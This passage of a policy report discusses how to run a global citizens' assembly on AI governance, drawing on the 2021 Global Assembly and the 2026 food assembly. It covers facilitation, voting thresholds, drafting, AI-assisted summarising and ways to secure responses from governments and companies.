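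5. **Full rehearsal.** Every group meets for three hours on the devices, in the places and at the time it will really use. Halfway through, each host switches off the main connection to see whether the backup works.
6. **Phones.** Each member opens every document and casts a practice vote on the cheapest phone in the group.
7. **Rule for lost connections.** The group agrees how long it will wait for someone who drops out, who will call them afterwards, and how they can still vote.

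If more than ten of the 100 members miss more than 15 minutes of the rehearsal, the organisers should postpone the opening until they have fixed the connections.

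## Running the discussion and agreeing on recommendations

The 2021 Global Assembly met 20 times, usually for three hours, and its members did most of their work in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. Even in the Saturday plenaries, members spent much of the time in these groups. Small groups give everyone a chance to speak, but someone has to combine the notes from 20 groups into one text.

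### A session from start to finish

Facilitators worked from timed plans, which Global Assembly later published. On 21 October 2021, the first day of the drafting stage, the plan was as follows:

1. **Check-in and overview:** 20 minutes.
2. **A new UN resolution on the right to a healthy environment:** 5 minutes of reading and 20 of discussion.
3. **Whether and how to enforce that right:** 35 minutes.
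4. **Break:** 10 minutes.
5. **A declaration on the "Rights of Mother Earth", drafted in Bolivia in 2010:** 50 minutes of reading and discussion.
6. **Ecocide:** a 10-minute video by the campaigner Jojo Mehta and 25 minutes of discussion.
7. **Close and survey:** 5 minutes.

This was too much for one session. Members had 25 minutes to consider a proposed new international crime, which, with translation, left each person in a group of five about three minutes to speak.

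### Five blocks in 2021, three stages in 2026

The 2021 organisers divided the sessions into five blocks. The 2026 organisers used three stages, based on Three Horizons, a planning method that covers the present, then a desirable future, then how to get there. The table sets the two designs side by side, using accounts by Global Assembly and Global Citizens' Assembly.

| Stage | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
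| Where are we now? | Block 1, four sessions: causes and effects of the crisis, and who governs it | Members' own experience, plus expert input on climate, diet, health and food production |
| Where do we want to go? | Block 2, four sessions: warming scenarios, ways to cut emissions, fairness | Future scenarios, political constraints and the main dilemmas between food and climate |
| How do we get there? | Block 3, four sessions: draft and vote. Block 4, two sessions: watch COP26 and discuss it. Block 5, six sessions: revise and vote again | Choose where to act, weigh who benefits and who loses, find ways to reduce the harm, then draft |

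The main difference is when members dealt with trade-offs. On 30 October 2021, just before the vote on the text for Glasgow, the organisers put members' questions to Robert Watson, who chaired the expert committee. One member asked for more information about the trade-offs between different courses of action. By then, members could only approve the text, reject it or abstain. The best discussion of trade-offs in the plan came on 7 December, after the summit. Facilitators asked how to balance cutting fossil fuels against the needs of the one person in ten who has no electricity, and who should pay for the change in poorer countries.

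In 2026 this work came before the drafting. Wilson writes for Democracy Without Borders that the call on farm subsidies took the longest to agree, which is plausible because the proposal would move money from some farmers to others. Members also rejected leaving the problem to shoppers' choices and demanded binding standards and penalties for companies. The new order probably helped, though the question was also narrower.

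An assembly on AI could require a trade-off sheet for every draft. Suppose a group proposes that no company may train a more capable AI system until outside inspectors have approved its safeguards. Its sheet might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Anyone the system might harm, and also the leading companies, if newcomers can't afford the inspections |
| Who loses? | Patients waiting for medicines the system might help to find, and countries hoping to catch up |
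| How can we reduce the harm? | Pay for inspections of small companies from public funds, and give inspectors 90 days to decide |
| What would make it fail? | One country with a leading company refuses to let inspectors in |

A group that fills this in may still want the proposal, but it will probably rewrite it.

### Why members behaved like pupils

Many members treated the 2021 assembly like a class. A Latin American member proudly told Curato and colleagues that "their teacher", the facilitator, had praised them. One observer noted that facilitators asked each person on screen in turn for an answer and then affirmed it, as in a recitation. Some facilitators lectured, and some added their own interpretations of the evidence and even their own values. One facilitator complained that members paraphrased the booklet and that asking what they thought or felt "just didn't [work]".

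The evaluators suggest that members used school as a model because few of them had taken part in a long deliberation. The session plans made this worse. Many members hadn't had time to prepare, so facilitators spent a good part of the sessions reading the booklet with them. Facilitators called the plan a "bible" and a "lifeline", but some didn't know why they had to read certain questions word for word. Many discussions also began by asking what had surprised members in a video, which encourages five people to answer separately instead of replying to each other.

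Members were most engaged when they made something themselves. Some made videos, with music and dance, about how the climate crisis affected their lives. In December the organisers used recorded statements by members as evidence, including two on energy by members from Britain and Poland. In an assembly on AI, each member could make a three-minute recording in the first week about where AI already affects their work or family, or why it doesn't. The groups would then start from something members know better than the facilitator.

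Facilitators should also have fewer topics per session and a say in the plan, as Curato and colleagues recommend. It would help if facilitators asked another member to respond to each speaker before commenting themselves.

### The coal plant nobody mentioned

A member from Southeast Asia wanted to talk about a Chinese-owned coal power plant on their home island but kept quiet to avoid hurting the feelings of a Chinese member in the group. Others told the evaluators how well everyone got on. A West African member described "harmony, understanding, and love".

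This was one story among 48 interviews, and nobody can count the objections that members kept to themselves. Groups sometimes disagreed, for example about how fast to phase out coal, but the evaluators found that criticism was rare. The assembly's own rules may have contributed. Members had adopted 11 "conversation principles", which included honesty but also friendship, joy and voicing disagreement politely. De Pryck and colleagues argue that facilitators can build trust by letting members see people discuss a contentious subject respectfully, rather than by avoiding it.

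Sensitive subjects in AI would often involve a member's own country. A Kenyan who has labelled violent images for an American company may not want to describe the work in front of an American. An Indian member may think China can't be trusted to keep an agreement, and a Chinese member may think the same of the United States. If they all stay polite, they will agree that countries should cooperate without discussing what happens when one of them breaks an agreement.

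Some Chinese members may also stay silent because they fear their government, and better facilitation can't remove that risk. Organisers shouldn't press anyone to criticise their own government and should let members skip a question without giving a reason.

### Techniques that make disagreement easier

The 2021 organisers had one good method, called "consolidated dissent". Editors collected minority opinions from all 20 groups, and on 26 October facilitators read them out without names. One was that developing countries with high emissions must also take responsibility, and another was that new laws on ecocide are no good unless somebody can enforce them. Facilitators then asked why people might feel this way and whether these opinions changed anyone's mind. The member with the coal plant could have raised the matter this way, but would first have had to tell somebody about it.

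Private written objections would solve that problem. In a three-hour drafting session on AI, a group could work on a single recommendation like this:

1. **Check-in (10 minutes).** The facilitator reads out the draft.
2. **Private vote (10 minutes).** Each member sends the notetaker a vote and one objection, even if they support the draft. The translator or host helps anyone who can't write.
3. **Objections (10 minutes).** The facilitator reads them out without names, mixed with two from other groups.
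4. **Discussion (50 minutes).** Members respond to the objections, starting with the one that most of them find hardest to answer.
5. **Break (10 minutes).**
6. **Trade-off sheet (30 minutes).** Members fill it in together.
7. **Amendments (40 minutes).** Members change the text or write a competing version.
8. **Second private vote (10 minutes).**
9. **Read-back (10 minutes).** The notetaker reads out the result, and members correct it.

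Everyone has to send an objection, so nobody looks hostile for having one. The two objections from other groups make it harder to guess who wrote what, which matters in a group of five.

Facilitators could also assign members to argue against the draft, whatever their own views. This makes disagreement less personal, but it is a poor substitute for real opponents. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more original ideas when someone sincerely disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. Role-play is therefore best kept for drafts that everyone in the group supports.

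Cases with invented countries are useful when naming real ones would be too sensitive. The facilitator might say that country A and country B have agreed to limit their AI systems, but A suspects B is secretly training a larger one. An American and a Chinese member can discuss inspections in this case without accusing each other. Before voting, the group should still ask whether its answer would work for the real countries.

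### From 20 sets of notes to one text

In 2021 four editors and a coordinator wrote the shared text. Notetakers recorded comments in each group, and the editors combined similar comments into statements, logging which comments went into each one. The groups then commented on the draft, and the editors revised it. Members saw drafts on 23, 26 and 30 October, so the editors had only a few days for each revision.

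A member's idea could change at several points on its way into the final text. A translator might shorten it, the notetaker might miss part of it, and the editors might merge it with a different idea. Notetakers told Curato and colleagues that uneven translation was among their biggest problems. The final text then had to go back through the translators before members could check it.

Merging proposals is the hardest distortion to notice because the result sounds reasonable. Suppose five groups want a ban on more capable AI systems, five want licences, five want voluntary standards and five want no limits. An editor could merge these into "advanced AI needs responsible oversight". Most members would approve this sentence, even though no group proposed it.

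Something similar may have happened to the declaration. The version for Glasgow called for carbon taxes and for moving financial support from fossil fuels to clean energy. Members then spent more sessions on energy, but the seven main points of the final version, Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (18 December), don't mention carbon taxes or fossil fuels. The point on energy asks for a "fair and just" transition with support for poorer people and countries. Members may have wanted a shorter and more general text, but combining comments from 20 groups also favours wording that nobody objects to.

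The handling of ecocide shows how little scrutiny a bold idea could get. In the plan for the session with Mehta's video, the only opposing material was a short passage that facilitators read out on why some governments oppose the idea. Members then had part of 45 minutes on 23 October and part of another 15 minutes on 26 October to discuss it. In the final vote on the Glasgow text, groups had 100 minutes for the title and at least 16 clauses, or about six minutes per clause.

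An assembly on AI can reduce these distortions with a few rules:

- Editors may merge two proposals only if the groups that made them agree. Otherwise, members vote on both.
- Five members, drawn by lot from different groups, sit with the editors and can see all the notes.
- After each draft, an outside checker picks 50 raw comments at random and asks the people who made them whether the draft treats them fairly.
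- Nobody votes on a text on the day they first see it.

The rule on merging will make the document longer and less elegant. It will also show decision-makers where members really disagreed.

### How much agreement a recommendation needs

Members voted on the 2021 declaration statement by statement. They could approve, reject or abstain, and gave a reason in one or two sentences. A statement needed a simple majority to pass. If one had failed, the editors would have rewritten it for another vote, but every statement passed in the first round. Members also voted on the question the experts had chosen for them, but only on 26 October, after almost three weeks of work on it. Global Assembly doesn't give vote percentages in its account of the process.

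Members sent their votes to their facilitator by private message, so the ballots weren't secret. Many members saw their facilitator as a teacher, which may have made some reluctant to vote no.

If all 105 members voted in 2026, 85% support meant that at least 90 backed each of the 22 calls and up to 15 opposed it or abstained. Neither Wilson nor Mehr Demokratie mentions a minimum level of support for a call to pass. Wilson reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points. If the organisers asked the same question before and after, between 56% and 71% of members already held this view beforehand. Deliberation would then have turned an existing majority into a very large one, which is impressive but doesn't show that it can win over a hostile group.

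High support for every recommendation can mean that members persuaded each other, or that controversial proposals were dropped before the vote. Organisers should therefore publish the proposals that failed. More than a dozen failed in Snohomish County, which makes it easier to believe that members there had a real choice.

The next table shows how many votes a recommendation needs in an assembly of 100 if everyone votes for or against.

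| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 26 |
| 85% | 85 | 16 |
| Consensus, meaning nobody objects | 100 | 1 |

Consensus gives every member a veto, including anyone under pressure from a government. With an 85% threshold, the 18 members from China or the 18 from India could block any recommendation on their own. High thresholds also encourage vague wording, since the easiest way to win the last ten votes is to delete whatever those ten people dislike. A simple majority avoids this, but a government can easily dismiss advice that 49 of 100 members opposed.

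Any of these rules except consensus can hide a split between regions. Imagine a vote on the inspection proposal in an assembly with the same regional balance as in 2021:

| Members from | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 5 | 18 | 22% |
| The rest of Asia | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| Africa | 15 | 2 | 88% |
| Europe, Oceania and the rest of the Americas | 13 | 5 | 72% |
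| **Total** | **69** | **31** | **69%** |

The proposal passes with more than two-thirds of the vote, although most members from the two countries where the inspectors would mainly work oppose it. A press release could still say that humanity wants inspections. Raising the threshold to three-quarters wouldn't guarantee support from those two countries' members, because the other 77 members could pass it without them.

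The best rule is probably to adopt a proposal if two-thirds of those voting support it in a secret ballot, with at least 80 members taking part. If a proposal passes but fewer than half the members from any of the four groups support it, the whole assembly spends one more session on it and votes again. If it still gets two-thirds, it is adopted, and the organisers publish the split between the groups next to it. Requiring a majority in every group would be a mistake, because 12 of the 23 Chinese and American members could then block a proposal that the other 88 members support. The five Americans are too few for the organisers to publish their votes separately.

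Any ten members who lose a vote should be able to add a 100-word statement explaining why they disagreed. It should appear on the same page as the recommendation, where it is most useful. In 2021, members' reasons for opposing or abstaining went into a separate explanatory note. The organisers planned to publish it in March 2022, four months after the Glasgow summit, when few negotiators would still have been looking for it.

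### AI as facilitator, summariser and drafter

The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation, now mainly of historical interest, is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Participants in small groups each wrote down their opinion on a question. A language model drafted several group statements, and another model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best overall predicted ranking, participants criticised it, and the first model revised it.

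The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time and found the AI's statements clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were fellow participants, not professional editors, and participants never talked to each other. The experiment showed that AI could write a good compromise, but did not test whether it could replace the discussion that leads members to change their minds.

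*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that applied related methods to a much harder conflict. More than 100 participants answered questions online over several months in 2024, and AI helped turn their answers into joint statements. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements. Reporting each side's support separately is a good model for an assembly on AI. But peacebuilders already want to find common ground, so people chosen by lottery may not agree as much.

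AI summaries are a weaker point. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and had 4,500 people judge AI summaries of those opinions. They used the judgements to train a model to rate summaries, then used it to test 18 language models. The language models tended to underrepresent minority positions. Newer models may do better, but organisers can't assume so, because members reading a fluent summary won't know what it left out.

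People may also trust the result less. In an experiment in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people about a deliberation with either AI or human facilitators. People were less willing to join the version with AI and expected it to be worse, especially if they were worried about AI's risks. An assembly that used AI facilitators could therefore lose some of the people who worry about these risks, whose views it most needs to hear.

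The most useful role for AI in an assembly is to check human work. It could compare a draft with all 20 sets of notes overnight and list every comment the draft leaves out, or measure how long each member has spoken, not counting translation. A person can quickly find any mistake the AI makes in either task. Human facilitators should run the groups, even if an AI could do so competently, because many people will want to know that humans led a discussion about controlling AI.

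### When AI helps write recommendations about AI

If an AI model drafts the recommendations, its developer has a financial interest in their wording. Even without deliberate interference by the company, a model trained to sound balanced might change "companies must stop" to "companies should proceed carefully", and the members might accept the change because the new sentence reads better. If critics later found even one such case, they could use it to discredit the whole document.

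People should write every recommendation, including the first draft, because later editors tend to keep the wording they start from. For checking, the organisers should use at least two models from competing developers, ideally one American and one Chinese. As with live captions, they should run the models on their own computers where they can. They should also publish their instructions to the models and all of the models' output, after removing details that could identify members.

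The organisers can also test each model for bias before the assembly starts. They take 100 critical comments about AI companies, make a copy in which the companies sell medicines instead, and ask the model to summarise both sets. Reviewers who don't know the purpose of the test then rate how critical each summary is. If the summaries about AI companies are consistently less critical, the organisers shouldn't use the model. Some comments won't make sense about medicines, so the organisers should leave those out or repeat the test with another industry, such as airlines.

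## Connecting the results to those who decide

The 2021 organisers called linking an assembly to a decision-making institution "docking", comparing it to joining two spacecraft. In practice, an institution can promise anything from accepting a document to holding a referendum, although the comparison suggests that two bodies are either linked or not.

### From a submission to a vote

The table lists five grades of docking, from the weakest to the strongest.

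| Grade | What the institution has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open submission | Accept a document, as it would from anyone | The written consultation before the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Speaking slot | Give members or organisers time at a meeting | The assembly's events at COP26 |
| Promised written response | Answer the recommendations by a set date | Ireland's Convention on the Constitution |
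| Agenda right | Debate the recommendations in a formal session | The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community |
| Trigger for a vote | Hold a vote or referendum on the proposal | British Columbia in 2005 |

Even the strongest grade doesn't guarantee that a proposal succeeds. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on the 2004 assembly's proposal for a new voting system. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

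A promise of a written response is probably the strongest link to decision-makers that a global assembly can hope for. Nobody can call a world referendum, and a right to put items on a UN agenda would need the agreement of member states, which guard their agendas closely. A promised written response is still much better than a speaking slot, because everyone can see which recommendations a government has failed to answer.

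*Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) borrows a related idea from research on national assemblies. Institutions can ignore an assembly that is "decoupled" from them, but a single institution can take over an assembly that is "tightly coupled" to it. The article recommends looser links with several institutions, with information flowing both ways. For example, negotiators would tell members which decisions are still open, and members would tell negotiators what they want.

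A government can promise to reply to an assembly within four months without gaining any power over its text, which it would gain by picking the question and the experts. To protect their independence, the 2021 organisers deliberately did not seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate secretariat. They could have asked governments to promise a reply without giving up any of that independence.

### What happened at COP26

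The assembly had prominent supporters at the Glasgow summit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called it "a practical way of showing how we can accelerate action". Alok Sharma, the summit's president, and Nigel Topping, the UN's climate action champion, also endorsed it. Curato and colleagues list five events in the blue zone, the area for accredited delegates, observers and journalists, and two in the green zone, which was open to the public. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at one of the green-zone events, the launch of the People's Declaration. By April 2023 the recording of the launch had about 7,800 views, the third most of any green-zone session on the summit's YouTube channel.

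None of these events was part of the negotiations. Neither the summit nor any individual government formally endorsed the declaration, and Conway-Lamb and colleagues found few references to the assembly by participating countries. The evaluators found "little evidence" that the assembly influenced global climate policy.

At the start, about 70% of members who answered the survey thought the assembly would make "a lot of" or "considerable" difference, but after the summit little more than 50% did. One member called the declaration "just one more great declaration of intent". The organisers later admitted that they had raised expectations too high. Even so, 97% of respondents considered the experience very or quite valuable, and some members became activists in their communities.

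Curato and colleagues give three reasons for the lack of policy influence:

- **Priorities.** The organisers concentrated on showing that a global assembly was possible.
- **Experience.** They knew how to run assemblies but knew little about climate diplomacy. "We are governance people, not climate people," one of them said.
- **The question.** It was so broad that it produced broad recommendations.

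Conway-Lamb and colleagues put more weight on timing and on the organisers' wish to stay independent. Funding came late, so the organisers were still working out how to reach decision-makers while the assembly was running. Members had only an interim declaration by the summit's first day, and one organiser acknowledged that the negotiation had happened "well in advance". The organisers expected coal and other fossil fuels to be a major topic in Glasgow and discussed steering members towards them, but decided to let members set their own agenda. The summit ended in a dispute over whether countries should "phase out" or "phase down" coal power, so a specific recommendation on coal would have been timely.

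The organisers had access to officials through their institutional advisory board, which included people from the UN climate secretariat and the British and Scottish governments. But none of these institutions had asked for the recommendations or promised to act on them, so the article describes the link as closer to decoupling than to loose coupling.

The article doesn't independently confirm the evaluation, since all six of its authors also worked on the evaluation and drew on the same data. Still, timing alone is enough to explain why the declaration didn't change the Glasgow texts.

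The sources agree more on the problem than on how to fix it. The evaluators suggest concentrating on a single item on the negotiators' agenda. They also raise the idea of adding a citizens' constituency to the nine groups through which observers take part in the climate talks, such as business, farmers and young people. It would give citizens a permanent presence but no vote. Conway-Lamb and colleagues doubt that the UN talks should be the only target, because the Paris Agreement leaves many of the important decisions to national governments. Their advice applies even more to AI, since no UN body decides what companies may build.

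### What the COP30 Citizens' Track grants

Brazil's COP30 presidency launched the Citizens' Track in Belém on 20 November 2025. It was meant to give citizens a regular place in the climate talks. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), a press release with a contact at the Iswe Foundation, promises ordinary citizens a "direct, formal role" in shaping international climate policy. The first cycle was to involve more than 100,000 people in 30 countries, with a target of one million by 2028.

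The presidency's actual offer was more modest, amounting to speaking slots at two meetings. Alice de Moraes Amorim Vogas, its programme director, confirmed that someone would formally present the findings at the mid-year climate conference in Bonn. The event page, Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, also mentions an invitation to report back at COP31. Neither the press release nor the event page mentions a decision by the countries in the climate talks or a duty for anyone to respond. In Global Citizens' Assembly's *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track*, the organisers themselves call the assembly a first step towards a formal track.

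The timing was much better than in 2021. Members finished their 22 Calls to Action on 14 March 2026, which left 12 weeks to brief negotiators before the Bonn meeting of 8 to 18 June (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). It is unclear whether the promised presentation took place. Mehr Demokratie reports that the organisers shared the calls with policymakers, scientists and journalists in June during London Climate Action Week, which is not a forum for negotiating climate agreements.

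COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, looked promising for an assembly on food because its first day focused on food, agriculture and health (Gustin, 2026, *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems*). But the negotiations on agriculture and food security broke down for the second year in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). There was therefore no agreement on agriculture that could have included any of the 22 calls. At least 32 countries also rejected the summit's main text, largely because it left out fossil fuels and had no concrete targets for climate finance.

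One decision, on making the transition to a green economy fair to workers, mentions agroecology, a form of farming that works with natural processes. Food campaigners welcomed this, but there is no sign that the assembly influenced it. It is also unclear whether the assembly reported back in Antalya. The invitation had come from Brazil, and a new host has its own priorities. An assembly on AI should therefore get its promises from institutions that will still be in charge when it reports.

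The talks on agriculture will resume in 2027, and the next summit is in Ethiopia. The calls could still be useful there if somebody keeps presenting them. Rich Wilson writes for Democracy Without Borders that whether governments listen "is up to them", and this is true when an assembly has only a speaking slot.

### When governments promised a response

National assemblies have had stronger promises. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. In June 2020 he accepted 146 of the 149 and rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit.

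Estimates of how many of the proposals France adopted vary widely. By late 2020 the government counted about 100 as wholly or partly under way. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about 10% had survived unchanged and that the government had rejected more than half. Much of the difference comes from how each side treated partial adoption. For example, members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours, and parliament set the limit at two and a half, which could be called either progress or dilution. Members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

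When Ireland set up the Convention on the Constitution in 2012, its government made a more precise promise, to respond in parliament within four months of each report and to give a date for a referendum on any recommendation it accepted. It missed the deadline for several reports. Between 2015 and 2024, Irish voters decided six questions that came out of the convention or later citizens' assemblies. They approved same-sex marriage, the legalisation of abortion and the removal of blasphemy from the constitution. They rejected a lower minimum age for presidents and two amendments on family and care, whose wording differed from what the assembly had proposed.

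This count is hard to dispute, but it covers only the recommendations that reached the ballot, and most of the convention's did not. Half of the six proposals failed, so triggering a vote does not guarantee that a proposal will pass.

The European Commission's citizens' panel on food waste shows a different difficulty, which is telling whether a panel influenced a decision or only agreed with it. In 2020, the Commission promised binding targets for reducing food waste. The panel made 23 recommendations in February 2023, and the Commission proposed the targets that July. Because the promise came before the panel, the proposal doesn't by itself show that the panel had any influence.

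Adoption rates also depend on how much an assembly asks for. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues examined what happened to 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were more likely to be adopted if they were cheap, didn't challenge existing policy and had support within the local authority. An assembly can therefore achieve a high adoption rate by recommending what the government already planned to do.

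Suppose an assembly on AI makes 20 recommendations, and a company adopts four in full and eight in part. The company can say it has adopted 60%, while its critics can say 20%. If the company had planned three of the four before the assembly met, the assembly can take credit for at most one full adoption, or 5% of its recommendations. The organisers should therefore ask each company and government to publish its existing plans before the first session. An independent evaluator can then compare their responses to the recommendations with those plans.

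### Where an assembly on AI could connect

As of December 2026, there are five main openings:

| Forum | What it decides | Place for citizens |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | Nothing binding; the co-chairs publish a summary | Written submissions and sessions for organisations |
| AI summit, Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027 | Probably voluntary declarations and commitments | None yet, but the host has supported work on a citizens' track |
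| G20 under Britain's 2027 presidency | Whether to adopt the proposed Manchester Compact, a political agreement | Groups for civil society, young people and others, but none chosen by lottery |
| Talks between the United States and China | Possible joint rules and a channel for reporting AI incidents | None |
| AI companies | What to train, test and release | Only what each company chooses to offer |

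The UN Global Dialogue has the widest membership. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that its first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* has separate high-level sessions for governments and for other participants. On the first morning, ministers had two hours on the benefits of AI and everyone else had one hour. An assembly could easily get a place in a session for other participants, where the people who could act on its recommendations might not be listening.

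Switzerland is the most promising host. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes an online workshop on citizens' voice in AI governance that the Democracy Section of the Swiss foreign ministry helped run in March 2026. The Swiss government also asked ICT4Peace, a technology and peace foundation, to hold an early workshop on the aims of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. About 40 people from government, business, academia and civil society took part, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. This suggests that organisations can still influence the agenda, at least if they know whom to contact.

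Britain's plan is newer. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An assembly's question about limits on AI would fit well under human oversight and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal, so the assembly's recommendations could affect its wording if they arrived early enough.

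The American and Chinese governments have the most power over the leading companies, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to reach. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they announced talks on AI and a channel for incidents in September. An assembly can't expect a seat at those talks. At best, it could get the same text to both delegations through officials each side trusts, possibly including its own scientists.

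The companies can act without waiting for a treaty. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, criticising the suggested measure but offering to collaborate. If companies can reply to each other within a week, they can reply to an assembly within four months. Meta has used forums to consult the public on its products, but no developer has promised to respond to recommendations on whether to build more capable systems.

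The forums that are easiest to enter generally decide the least. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that company leaders now take part in international meetings and that China wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance. An assembly that reported only to a UN or European meeting could therefore miss both the companies and the Chinese government. It should present its text at one open forum for publicity and separately ask individual governments and companies for written replies.

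### The July 2026 proposal for a Citizens' Track on AI

The white paper behind the Citizens' Track on AI proposes "docking points", openings for leaders to "hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberation. It lists three expected benefits: policies and AI models that better reflect what people want, more say for communities, and stronger accountability.

The proposal's request to officials is rather weak, because they could hear, consider and engage with a recommendation just by sitting on a panel about it. The proposal's summary includes no deadline or duty to reply. It also includes the claim that participatory processes have successfully brought people into technical global discussions. COP26 supports that claim in the sense that citizens were admitted to the venue, but not in the sense that they changed the outcome.

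The campaigners had tried to influence the UN Global Dialogue through its written consultation before it began. In *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Davies (2026) urged the organisers to make use of the public's desire to be included in debates about AI. The white paper came out on 6 July, the day the Dialogue opened. Connected by Data (2026) reports that a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute launched the track on 7 July. On 8 July, after the Dialogue had closed, the campaign held a workshop at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. In *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes the workshop's purpose as planning practical next steps for the UN process and the 2027 summit.

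Officials have been friendly but haven't committed themselves. The Swiss foreign ministry gave early support, and the Dialogue's co-chairs spoke at a separate meeting for civil society, business and academics (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). That meeting drew 180 people to the Palais des Nations on the same day as the campaign's workshop (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). CADE's list of the main themes in the co-chairs' summary includes human rights, child protection and "multistakeholder engagement", but doesn't mention deliberation by ordinary citizens. In UN language, a stakeholder is usually an organisation. No government or UN body seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the proposal.

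The campaign might get a clearer answer from a narrower request, such as asking the Swiss government to reply in writing, by a fixed date, to the recommendations of one assembly. Officials could refuse, but if they agreed, they would have to produce a reply.

### Which meetings a new assembly could reach

The 2026 assembly took about four months to get from the location lottery to the first session, two months to deliberate and another three to present the results in London. The next table applies this schedule to the coming meetings. The last column shows the latest the lottery could take place if members finished their text on the day of the meeting, as they more or less did in Glasgow.

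| Meeting | Date | Latest lottery for a nine-month schedule | Latest lottery for a text on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, New York | May 2027 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| AI summit, Geneva | 21 and 22 June 2027 | September 2026 | 21 December 2026 |
| G20 leaders' summit, Britain | November 2027 (assumed) | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| UN review of the Global Digital Compact | April 2028 (assumed) | July 2027 | October 2027 |

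It is too late for the New York meeting. A full assembly could reach the Geneva summit only if the organisers held the lottery within about two weeks, without a commissioner, a budget or a question. Nobody would then have time to read the text they presented. An assembly could in theory be ready for the G20 summit, but a lottery in February 2027 would leave about two months to raise at least $1 million, and diplomats will probably settle most of the compact's wording before the leaders meet.

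The fourth option is the most realistic. The Global Digital Compact is the 2024 agreement in which UN member states decided to set up both the Dialogue and the scientific panel on AI. They are due to review it during the General Assembly session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. A possible timetable would be:

1. **January to June 2027.** The organisers raise money, appoint the board, settle the question and apply for official approval in countries that require it.
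2. **February to April 2027.** Local groups discuss the question, and the organisers send a summary to the Swiss summit team in May.
3. **21 and 22 June 2027.** At the Geneva summit, governments and companies announce that they will respond to the assembly.
4. **July 2027.** The organisers hold the location lottery.
5. **November 2027 to January 2028.** The assembly meets.
6. **April 2028.** Members present the recommendations at the UN and to everyone who promised a reply.
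7. **August 2028.** The replies are due.

This plan uses the Geneva summit to secure promises rather than deliver results, which suits an event with many ministers and chief executives. Adding a deliberative poll and a final session would delay the recommendations by three months, to July 2028, possibly after the review meeting. The other risk is official approval. If it takes a full year in China, the assembly would have to start at least two months later or begin without its Chinese members. Starting without them would be worse, because a delay would lose the assembly one meeting, while their absence would weaken its case everywhere.

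### A model response clause

Governments and companies should sign a promise to answer the assembly's recommendations, and they should sign it before the location lottery. If they can wait until they have seen the recommendations, only those that like them will agree to answer. The four-month deadline in the clause below comes from Ireland.

> [Name] will not ask to see or change the assembly's recommendations before the assembly publishes them, and will publish a written reply within 120 days of receiving the final text. For each recommendation, the reply will state whether [Name] accepts it, accepts part of it, rejects it or has no power to act on it, and why. If [Name] accepts only part, it will quote the words it does not accept. For everything it accepts, [Name] will name the person responsible, give a completion date and state whether it had planned the measure before the assembly first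 met. Within 30 days of the reply, a minister or senior executive will answer assembly members' questions in a public session. One year after the reply, [Name] will report on its progress, and an independent evaluator will check the report. If [Name] misses a deadline, the organisers will announce this on the page that carries the recommendations.

The second point responds to what happened in France, where the government presented a two-and-a-half-hour limit as acceptance of the four-hour limit that had been recommended. A government can't do this if it has to quote the words it rejects. The third point makes it possible to tell whether a recommendation influenced a decision or only coincided with it, which was not possible with the food waste panel's recommendations.

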